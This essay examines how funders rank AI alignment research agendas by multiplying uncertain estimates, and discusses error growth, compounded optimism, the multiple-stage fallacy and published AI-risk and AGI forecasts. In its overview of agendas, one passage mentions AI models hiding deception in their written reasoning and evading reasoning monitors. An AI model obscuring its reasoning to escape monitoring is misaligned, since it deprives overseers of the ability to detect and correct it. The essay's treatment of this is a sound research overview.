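# Discounting long speculative causal chains when ranking alignment research agendas

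## What is compared when alignment research is ranked

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations pay for it, and they have to choose among far more proposals than they can fund. One way to choose is to estimate how much good each proposal would do by breaking it into steps, guessing a number for each step and multiplying the guesses together. The product is called a chain estimate, and each step is a link. For a course that trains new researchers, the links might include the number of people who attend, the share who change career and the share whose work ends up making AI safer. There is often little evidence for these guesses. A persistent worry is that an estimate becomes less trustworthy as more guesses go into it, so a funder who picks the largest estimate may be picking the least reliable one.

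### Alignment and research agendas

Short definitions of alignment sound alike. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as "Creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values" and adds that current work leans towards behaviour. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also funds research, describes a search for ways to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight.

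Researchers disagree about what alignment should achieve, not just how to word it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that are all called "AI alignment". Some researchers call an AI system aligned if it reliably does the task that its users or developers set. Others consider the system in its social setting and call it misaligned if its outputs create or worsen harmful trends, such as the spread of misinformation. The oldest use of the term concerns very capable future systems that might pursue goals contrary to human interests and escape human control.

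These ideals can conflict. Research that makes language models hallucinate less (state fewer falsehoods as fact) is progress for anyone who wants a reliable tool. But as Jha and colleagues point out, a researcher worried about takeover may count the same work as a loss, because it makes AI systems more competent without adding specific countermeasures to keep them safe. So two funders could agree on every number in a chain and still disagree about whether the product counts for or against the research. A ranking makes sense only once the funder has decided which outcome the chain should end in.

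A research agenda is a programme of work with a stated problem, a method, and a reason to think that success would make AI safer. The field calls this reason a "theory of change". Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, catalogued dozens of agendas in 2025 and recorded a theory of change for most of them. For example, many AI systems write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and one agenda is to monitor that text for signs of deception before a harmful output follows. According to the catalogue, this works only if the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning and training doesn't push the model to obscure it. Another agenda is to break a model down into components that perform identifiable computations, in the hope that researchers could then predict its behaviour in new situations and modify its goals safely. Each theory of change is a causal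 chain with no probabilities attached to its steps. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the catalogue is more useful for learning what people are trying than for judging what works.

Funders also write agendas. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two challenges: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them in the first place. Under these challenges, it lists questions for many disciplines, some in much more detail than others, and cautions that the amount of detail does not indicate importance. Such a list defines what is in scope but does not determine which proposal should be funded.

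### Why someone has to rank

The Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI set up in 2025, made that choice. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101 for full applications. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, roughly one in thirteen of those who first applied. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and the fund totalled £27 million.

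One winning group, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, is using the theory of incentives to design rules around deployed AI systems. Two other winners, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, are working on a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict and steer. The two projects have no obvious common unit of measurement, but a board with a fixed budget still has to decide whether each is worth more than the proposals it turns away.

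Alignment research is short of time as well as money. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, said in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) that progress on alignment is "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". Casper and Mindermann also find that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace investment in safety. Rejected applicants can't count on a second chance. In February 2026 UK AISI expected to open another round that summer, but it later announced that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

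### Doing research and training researchers

The projects above are object-level research, meaning work on the alignment problem itself through experiments, theory or tool-building. Money can also go to talent-pipeline work, which funders often call capacity building or field-building. This includes courses, fellowships, events and groups meant to bring people into the field. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, also includes books, videos and other content, on the grounds that they have changed people's careers too.

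Asya Bergal works on capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. She believes that many recent hires in technical and policy jobs would do more good by building up the field. In her essay, she writes that she doesn't "have a rigorous method of comparing" the two kinds of work and that people could make a variety of plausible cases. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so the lack of a rigorous method has some practical importance.

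The two kinds of work overlap. Bergal notes that direct work can also build capacity, for instance by producing evidence that an area contains important problems. She quotes a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who says that people doing direct work should spend more of their time helping with capacity building. Still, grant applicants usually seek funding for one or the other, and the two have quite different causal chains.

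### Two invented grants

Suppose a funder has £200,000 and two applications, each for the full amount. The funder measures both in used results, meaning findings that someone who builds or oversees AI systems applies.

Grant A pays one researcher for a year. It is uncertain whether the work will succeed and, if it does, whether anyone will use the result. Grant B pays for a training programme, and five things have to go right. The programme has to reach people, some of them have to change career because of it, and some of those have to become good researchers. They then have to work on something useful, and somebody has to use their results in time to affect the AI systems people are worried about.

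| Grant | Link | Guess | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The work succeeds | 0.4 | Read the results after a year |
| A | Someone uses the result, if the work succeeds | 0.5 | Look for uptake over the following years |
| B | People whom the programme reaches | 100 | Count them |
| B | Share who change career because of it | 0.1 | Compare them with similar people who did not attend |
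| B | Share of those who become able researchers | 0.3 | Follow them for several years and assess their work |
| B | Share of those who work on something useful | 0.5 | Needs a judgement about which agendas are useful |
| B | Results per remaining person that someone uses in time | 0.4 | Visible only afterwards |

For Grant A, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 used results. For Grant B, it is 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. By this estimate, the training programme is three times as good.

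The multiplication is valid only if each share applies to the people who got past the link before. It also matters that B's second link contains the words "because of it". Someone who attends a course and then becomes a researcher might have done so anyway, and the funder wants the counterfactual impact: the difference between what happens with the programme and what would have happened without it. (For Grant A, assume that nobody else would have paid the researcher.)

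The last link in Grant B's causal chain is disputed. One commenter on Bergal's essay guesses that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems. Someone replying to another comment reports that in many cases people start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. Neither offers data, and the grant's value depends directly on who is right.

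### Averages, spreads and the log scale

The figure of 0.2 for Grant A is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. The grant has a one in five chance of producing one used result and a four in five chance of producing none, so its expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. A funder who made 100 grants like it should expect about 20 used results.

An expected value is a mean, or ordinary average, and it can differ greatly from the median, which is the middle value when the outcomes are listed in order. If five training programmes produce 0, 1, 1, 2 and 16 researchers, the mean is 4 and the median is 1. Most of the programmes produce far fewer than 4 researchers, but the mean is still the right figure for a funder who pays for all five, because together they produce 20.

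The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The values 8, 8, 12 and 12 have a mean of 10 and each lies 2 away from it, so their standard deviation is 2. Many quantities roughly follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve for which about 68 per cent of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, those ranges are 80 to 120 and 60 to 140.

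Errors in a chain estimate are seldom so symmetrical. Someone who guesses that 10 per cent of attendees will change career could easily be out by a factor of two in either direction. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) work through the same case with the number 10 in *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for pharmacologists. Doubling 10 adds 10, while halving it subtracts only 5. A log scale makes these two steps the same size by plotting each number as the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it. On that scale, 5 is at about 0.70, 10 at 1 and 20 at about 1.30. On the ordinary scale, the imbalance also raises the mean outcome to 12.5 if doubling and halving are equally likely.

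A quantity is log-normal when its logarithm follows a normal distribution. One standard deviation on the log scale then corresponds to multiplying or dividing by some factor. If the guess of 10 per cent is the median and the factor is 2, there is about a 68 per cent chance that the true share lies between 5 and 20 per cent. There is about a 95 per cent chance that it lies between 2.5 and 40 per cent, because two standard deviations correspond to a factor of 4. This is only an approximation for links that are shares or probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

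The log scale suits chain estimates because they are products. Motulsky and colleagues simulated throwing four dice 1,000 times; the sums were distributed symmetrically, while the products had a long tail of high values. They also drew two small samples from log-normal distributions whose medians differed fourfold. An analysis that assumed normal distributions was inconclusive about whether the groups differed. An analysis on the log scale estimated that the second group was 2.9 times as high as the first, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.24 to 6.93. Grants are also compared by ratio, with B leading A by a factor of three.

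### What a mark-down would have to correct

Grant A is uncertain in two ways. First, the work may fail. The 0.4 chance of success already includes that risk, so a funder who marked the grant down again for being risky would count the same doubt twice. Second, the 0.4 is itself a guess, and the true chance might be 0.2 or 0.8. Statisticians call this kind of error in an estimate noise, as distinct from real differences between projects. Noise is especially harmful in a ranking because the top proposal is likely to be one that was overestimated (the optimizer's curse).

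B's estimate rests on five numbers and A's on two, so the funder must decide whether to discount B's estimate more than A's, and by how much. The ranking depends on the size of the discount. If the funder leaves A's estimate unchanged, halving B's still puts B ahead, 0.3 to 0.2, but dividing B's by four puts A ahead, 0.2 to 0.15.

The number of links in a chain does not determine how doubtful it is, since anyone can add links by describing the same steps in more detail. Splitting "the work succeeds" into "the hypothesis is right", "the experiment is sound" and "the finding holds for larger models" would leave Grant A exactly as doubtful as before. The first link of Grant B could likewise be split into applications, admissions and attendance, which would add almost no error because the organisers can count all three.

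The size of the correction should depend on how uncertain each number is and whether anyone can test it. Suppose Grant A's researcher is developing a method meant only for AI systems far more capable than any that exist. Nobody could check the step from success to use until such systems arrived. Grant B's organisers could follow up their trainees within a couple of years, compare them with applicants they had turned away, and replace the guess of 0.1 with something close to a measurement. The grant with two links might well then need the larger correction.

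## How errors grow when uncertain factors are multiplied

An error in one number matters more in a product than in a sum. If a funder guesses 10 and 90 and the 10 should have been 20, the sum should be 110 instead of 100, but the product should be 1,800 instead of 900. In a chain estimate, an error in any link changes the product by the same proportion, so the product's uncertainty depends on how the links' errors combine.

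### From one uncertain link to five

Taking logs turns the product of a chain's links into a sum, since log(0.4 × 0.5) = log 0.4 + log 0.5, so the errors in the logs also add. Suppose these errors are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Some will push the product up and others down, so they partly cancel. The variance of the total log error (the square of its standard deviation) is then the sum of the variances for each link.

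If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 3 for every link, each link has a standard deviation of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and a variance of about 1.21. Grant A's two links have a combined variance of 2.41 and a standard deviation of 1.55, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.55, or 4.7. Grant B's five links have a combined variance of 6.03 and a standard deviation of 2.46, or a factor of 11.7. If all five estimates were off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the combined error would be a factor of 3^5, or 243.

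The product of many independent factors tends towards a log-normal distribution, while their sum tends towards a normal one (Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, 2001, *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences*). The University of Texas lecture notes *Lognormal Distribution* give the example of a pollutant that is diluted repeatedly. With only two or five links the tendency is weak, but if each link is log-normal, the product is exactly log-normal. A desk calculator is then enough to work out the uncertainty, as Slob (1994) points out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*.

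| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 2 | 5 |
| Product of the guesses, read as medians | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Factor for one standard deviation | 4.7 | 11.7 |
| Range with a 68 per cent chance of holding the true value | 0.04 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 7.0 |
| Mean divided by median | 3.3 | 20 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 12.3 |

A factor of 3 is too pessimistic for at least one link, because Grant B's organisers can count who attends. With attendance known, the uncertainty in B's product falls from a factor of 11.7 to a factor of 9. Links also usually differ in how uncertain they are. If one link is uncertain by a factor of 10 and four others by a factor of 1.5, the product is uncertain by a factor of 11.5, only slightly more than the first link alone. *Limiting the propagation of error in probabilistic risk assessment*, which models the health risks of mercury from burning coal, likewise reports that the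 most uncertain input controls the spread of the result, and that adding better-known inputs has little or no effect.

For some questions, a factor of 3 greatly understates the uncertainty. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates gave a median probability of 2 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample some examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds of "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, so changing how the question was asked moved the answer by a factor of 600,000. Guesses about trainees' careers have firmer bounds than this, but the last link in an alignment chain often concerns something close to extinction.

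### When the high mean is the right answer

The long upper tail of a log-normal quantity makes its mean larger than its median by a factor of exp(variance/2). That factor is exp(2.41/2) = 3.3 for Grant A and exp(6.03/2) = 20 for Grant B.

Suppose each guess is a median. Multiplying the medians gives 0.6 used results for Grant B, but its expected value is 12.3, which increases its lead over Grant A from three times to 18 times. If the funder really is that uncertain, 12.3 is the correct expected value, even though most programmes would fall far short of it. So uncertainty alone, taken at face value, raises the long chain's expected value and can move it up the ranking.

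If the guesses are means and the links are independent, 0.6 is already the expected value. The median for B, the training programme, is then about 0.03, against 0.06 for A, so B is three times as good as A on average but half as good in the typical case. People who enter an estimate such as 0.3 in a spreadsheet seldom specify whether it is a mean or a median.

The multipliers of 3.3 and 20 are also too high for these two grants, because tripling a share of 0.4 gives 1.2, and a share cannot exceed 1. Capping every share and probability at 1 lowers the multipliers to about 1.4 and 9.

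In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which asks why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show that a high expected number of civilisations can coexist with a substantial chance of there being none. In their toy example, the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each factor gives a probability of one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 expected civilisations and almost no chance of being empty. When they simulated the uncertainty in the nine factors instead, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time, even though the expected number was still 100.

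"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" randomly combines published estimates for each factor in the Drake equation, a standard formula for the number of detectable civilisations. The results have a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100.

### Optimism, missing links and dependence

A high mean is reliable only if the guesses and the spread around them are sound. The guesses can mislead when each one is slightly too optimistic, because consistent overestimates compound, whereas random errors partly cancel. If each guess is 25 per cent too high, the product is 1.6 times what it should be over two links and 3.1 times over five. Correcting for this would cut B's lead over A from 3 times to about 1.5 times.

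Risk analysts know the reverse of this problem as compounded conservatism. When a regulator picks a cautiously high value for each factor in a health risk, the product is far more cautious than any single factor. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, works through the log-normal case. If five equally uncertain factors are each set at their 90th percentile, the product is at about its 99.8th percentile. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that this happened in the US programme for cleaning up toxic sites, where the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance combined cautious assumptions and so demanded much cleaner sites than the agency's own criteria for acceptable risk required.

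A chain can also omit a link. Grant B's chain has no link for whether trainees stay in the field. If half leave before producing anything, 0.6 becomes 0.3. Some missing links have a negative value, such as gains in AI capability, which some researchers count as a loss. If a fifth of used results each did as much harm as each of the others did good, the net value would be 60 per cent of the estimate. An estimate can also be too low if the chain ignores other routes to the same outcome.

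Dependence between links causes a subtler error. Suppose half of all training programmes persuade 15 per cent of attendees to change career and the other half persuade 5 per cent, which averages to the 0.1 in Grant B's chain. Suppose also that the more persuasive programmes attract weaker candidates, so that only 15 per cent of their career changers become able researchers, against 45 per cent in the other programmes. That averages to the chain's 0.3. Multiplying the averages gives 0.03 able researchers per attendee, but both kinds of programme produce 0.0225, so the chain's estimate is a third too high. If the more persuasive programmes attracted the stronger candidates instead, the true average would be 0.0375 and the chain's estimate would be too low.

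The errors may also be correlated, because a person who is too hopeful about the field will probably overestimate several links. If the errors in every pair of Grant B's links have a correlation of 0.5, the product's uncertainty grows from a factor of 11.7 to a factor of 70. With the same correlation, Grant A's uncertainty grows only from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 6.7.

Correcting for dependence between factors is hard without data. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies two log-normal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and asks how often the product exceeds 14. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values, gives 6.5 per cent if the quantities are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent. Even a measured correlation doesn't determine the answer, since many patterns of dependence share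 the same correlation.

### A mean that rests on its tail

In *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) concluded that the distribution shapes analysts choose for their inputs probably affect the result more than whether they include correlations.

Half of Grant B's mean of 12.3 comes from the 0.7 per cent of cases in which the programme yields more than 250 used results. Nobody expects that many from 100 attendees. The calculation includes such cases only because a log-normal curve has no upper limit, and a funder who wanted to check would have to follow about 140 such programmes to expect to see one. If each link is uncertain by a factor of 2 instead of 3, the median stays at 0.6 but the mean drops to 2. With a factor of 4, the mean is 73. Few people could tell by introspection whether their guess about future researchers is accurate to within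 a factor of 2 or 4.

Ferson is wary of assuming a distribution without evidence for one. If one factor lies between 0.2 and 0.4, another lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known, we can conclude only that their product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Ferson put this problem to an email list of risk analysts, and almost a third of the 55 who replied wanted to treat it probabilistically, mostly by simulation. That produces a curve with a peak in the middle, which can be mistaken for knowledge but comes entirely from assuming that all values in each range are equally likely. Ferson's view is strict, since a funder choosing between grants needs some expected value, and a range alone may not rank them. But it explains why a mean computed from guessed distributions should be trusted less than one computed from records.

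### Bates's estimate of AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, applied Sandberg and colleagues' method to the danger from AI. Bates entered it in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that estimated a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists. The essay used a six-step model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which every step must occur for an out-of-control AI to disempower humanity permanently. Bates asked 42 people from online forums for the probability of each step. The average answer for each step ranged from 57 to 97 per cent, and multiplying the six averages gave 18.7 per cent.

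Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the products were below 3 per cent, while about one in twenty was 50 per cent or higher. A single very low answer makes the product small even if the other five are high. The simple mean was 9.65 per cent. Bates's headline figure of 1.6 per cent was a geometric mean of the odds, an average taken on a log scale, which is much closer to the typical result.

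Bates concluded that the world is probably low-risk. But a funder who wants the expected loss needs the simple mean, which is six times the headline figure. If a world with a 1 per cent risk and a world with a 99 per cent risk are equally likely, the overall risk is 50 per cent, regardless of the average of the logs.

The main objection is that the method treats a forecaster's answers to different steps as independent. Suppose one forecaster gives 10 per cent for each of six steps and another gives 99 per cent. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives one in a million and 94 per cent, which average to 47 per cent. Picking each step's answer from either forecaster at random gives products that average only 2.6 per cent. This treats the pessimist and the optimist as if each were right about some of the steps, when their disagreement probably comes from a single difference in how they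 see the problem. Bates accepted this as the essay's biggest limitation and tested it by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The simple mean rose from about 9.6 to 17.3 per cent and the geometric mean from 1.6 to 2.3 per cent. The finding about the typical result therefore holds up fairly well, but mixing the respondents' answers had removed almost half of the mean. A funder who collects guesses from several reviewers could avoid the problem by multiplying each reviewer's own guesses together before averaging.

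### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that the chain has the right structure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what happens if it doesn't. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

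P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

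Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws among theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory of its heat left out radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons where they had predicted 4 to 8. A Mars probe was lost in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The calculation in a chain estimate is also prone to error. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in roughly 88 per cent of spreadsheets in real use.

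Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle collider near Geneva, whose safety report they thought should not be the final word. They also examine an earlier safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in New York, which used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real flaw in the analysis: the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, though it relied on further assumptions. *Judicial Review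 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a physicist's spoken remark that the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider were below 1 in 10^40, because the chance of a mistake in reaching such a number is vastly greater than the number itself.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in an argument could mean the risk is either higher or lower than estimated. But when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher, so doubt raises it. Doubt likewise lowers an extremely high estimate. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because adding a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions reduces the chance that both fail.

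For a grant, the adjustment is usually much milder. If each link in the reasoning has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, Grant A's argument has about a 10 per cent chance of failing somewhere and Grant B's about 23 per cent. If a grant achieves nothing when its argument fails, A's estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.18 and B's from 0.6 to 0.46, so B still ranks higher. Even if A's estimate stayed at 0.2, B's argument would need more than a two in three chance of failure for A to rank higher. Doubt about an argument can raise the estimate of a one-in-a-billion risk a thousandfold, but a 50 per cent doubt only halves a large expected value. If a long tail has made the mean twenty times the median, halving the mean still leaves it at ten times the median.

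## When a long chain gives too low an answer

Small errors compound as fast downward as upward, so multiplying many slightly pessimistic guesses gives a product that is far too low. The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this downward error the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post. Someone commits it by splitting an outcome into many stages, giving the stages probabilities that are too low and multiplying them, which makes the outcome look much less likely than it is.

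### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for US president, and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying the six chances gives about 1.6 per cent, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2 per cent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's numbers he had a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, gave him 74 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as saying later that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

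One upset doesn't prove that a 2 per cent forecast was unreasonable, because about one in fifty events given that probability should happen. Yudkowsky grants that a low initial probability might have been sensible. He criticises the way Silver reached it and identifies three things that usually go wrong.

The main one concerns conditional probability. Each stage needs a probability that assumes the earlier stages have already succeeded. For three stages, the rule is:

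P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose surprise front-runners come in two equally common kinds. A passing fad has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each stage, while a candidate with lasting support has a 90 per cent chance. Nobody can tell them apart beforehand, so a front-runner's chance of surviving any one of the six stages, considered alone, is 50 per cent. But a candidate who survives the first stage probably has lasting support, which raises the chance of surviving the second to 82 per cent and each later stage to about 90. The chance of surviving all six is 27 per cent, 17 times the result of multiplying six 50 per cent chances together. After four successes, the chance of surviving the last two stages is 81 per cent, close to the markets' 74.

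Yudkowsky says that knowing the rule isn't enough, because people adjust far less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. A commenter on the post illustrates this with the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3 per cent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, something must have changed. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. Making such adjustments across some 30 separate probabilities is daunting.

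People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 1. The markets' 74 per cent for Trump's last two stages implied something like 90 per cent for one and 80 for the other, and a forecaster who gave those figures without citing a market would have sounded overconfident. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent can't give a ten-stage outcome more than an 11 per cent chance, however likely it is. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially reluctant to give high probabilities, and that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

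The third problem is that an outcome may happen by another route. The product is the probability that every listed stage happens, and it equals the probability of the outcome only if the outcome requires all of them. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

### Kaufman's defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's cryonics estimate a ridiculous example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that the estimate had used conditional probabilities, as a footnote explained. He had thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a society that got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He had also considered other routes, such as physical revival instead of scanning and simulating the brain, which he thought had less than a 0.1 per cent chance. Kaufman accepted that it is very hard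 to imagine earlier successes vividly enough. He called this a real downside of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously, but still thought the method was good in general.

The product rule is a theorem, so a wrong answer has to come from the numbers or the choice of stages. Silver's case fits this. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* blames many analysts' belief that traditional signs of strength, such as fund-raising and the party's backing, would decide the nomination. That belief made it hard for them to accept the polls. A forecaster who held it would probably have given Trump a low chance even without splitting the forecast into stages.

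Whether the method is biased low in practice is an open question. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw no particular evidence that the error happens often and worried more about people who trust badly oversimplified models. Another recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Kaufman pointed to conversion funnels, in which a business estimates what share of people will complete each step towards, say, a purchase. He finds these estimates much more accurate than a single guess at the overall rate.

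Funnels are a favourable case because a business can measure and correct each step. People running a training programme can do the same with its early links, but not with a step such as "this method will still work on much more capable AI systems". There are too few anecdotes on either side to justify raising or lowering the estimate for every long chain by default.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

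Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a long chain to forecast transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They wrote their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, for a contest run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The chain has ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

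| Step, by 2043 | Probability (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60 |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40 |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16 |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60 |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46 |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70 |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90 |
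| Wars do not | 70 |
| Pandemics do not | 90 |
| Severe depressions do not | 95 |
| All ten | 0.4 |

The five technical steps multiply to about 1 per cent and the five hazards to 38 per cent. The paper's two forecasters discuss Silver's six stages and deny making the same mistakes. They also put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41 per cent. Ten steps can produce that figure only if they average about 91 per cent each, so the forecasters were evidently willing to assign high probabilities when the deadline was later.

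In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1 likely*, a critic objected that the chain requires success at every step, when a surplus at one step can make up for a shortfall at another. Much better algorithms, for example, would need fewer chips. The critic gave the analogy of five normally distributed quantities. Their sum has a 50 per cent chance of being above its mean, but requiring each quantity to be above its own mean gives 1 in 32, or 3 per cent. One of the forecasters replied that conditional probabilities already allow for this, because success at one step raises the chance of success at the next. The critic conceded that the section on running costs did consider algorithms much better than the brain, but then couldn't see what the earlier figures of 60 and 40 per cent represented.

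The critic and the forecaster also disagreed about a route that the table leaves out. The critic thought AI could first automate research and development, which would then speed up everything else, including robots. The forecaster expected learning from the physical world to be a bottleneck, citing self-driving cars, but agreed that mastering AI research first was one possible path.

The forecaster and the critic disagreed most deeply about which of them was overconfident. The forecaster considered the individual numbers very uncertain and wrote that "it's precisely our uncertainty about the future which leads to a small product". On this view the critic was the confident one, and the arithmetic partly supports this, since anyone who thinks the outcome as likely as not must give the ten steps an average probability of 93 per cent. But 0.4 per cent is also a very confident answer. Being unsure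 about each step justifies near-certainty that the whole chain will fail only if the doubts are largely separate, and doubts about algorithms, learning speed and running costs are mostly doubts about how fast AI will improve.

Some of the paper's inputs are already out of date. It put Nvidia's revenue from data-centre chips at about $16 billion a year. In *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, Xinhua (November 2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. The paper also put the cost of running an AGI at $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and that its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given.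 Agents that can't complete about half of such tasks without help are not transformative AGI, so the steps on algorithms and cost remain open, but the paper's probability of 16 per cent for the cost step now looks much too low.

Making the chip step certain raises the total only from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. Making the algorithm and cost steps certain as well raises it to 9 per cent. If that much progress also raised the learning and robot steps to 80 per cent each, the total would be 24 per cent, sixty times the original, without any change to the five hazards.

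### Routes that a research proposal leaves out

Research often has benefits that its proposal didn't mention. For example, monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out works only if that text reflects how the models reason. If researchers found that it doesn't, developers would learn not to rely on it. That finding would be valuable, but it adds nothing to an estimate that counts only the chain ending in successful monitoring.

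The chains for the two invented grants have the same gap. Suppose Grant A's researcher builds a testing tool along the way, and there is a 30 per cent chance that another team will use it whether or not the main work succeeds. If the funder counts this as a used result, A's expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.5, close to B's 0.6. In Grant B's chain, seven of the ten attendees who change career do not become able researchers and so count for nothing, even though some may run experiments for others or manage a research group. If each of the seven adds 0.05 used results, B's expected value rises to 0.95.

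A funder who distrusts long chains might cut the estimate by a fixed share for every link. At 30 per cent per link, A falls to 0.098 and B to 0.101, so the penalty removes almost all of B's lead without any new evidence about either grant. It also rewards vague proposals, since describing Grant A's first link as three links would cut its estimate to 0.048. For both grants, the penalty lowers the estimate, whereas counting the missing routes should raise it. Applying no correction is no safer, because the numbers in the chain may still be too optimistic.

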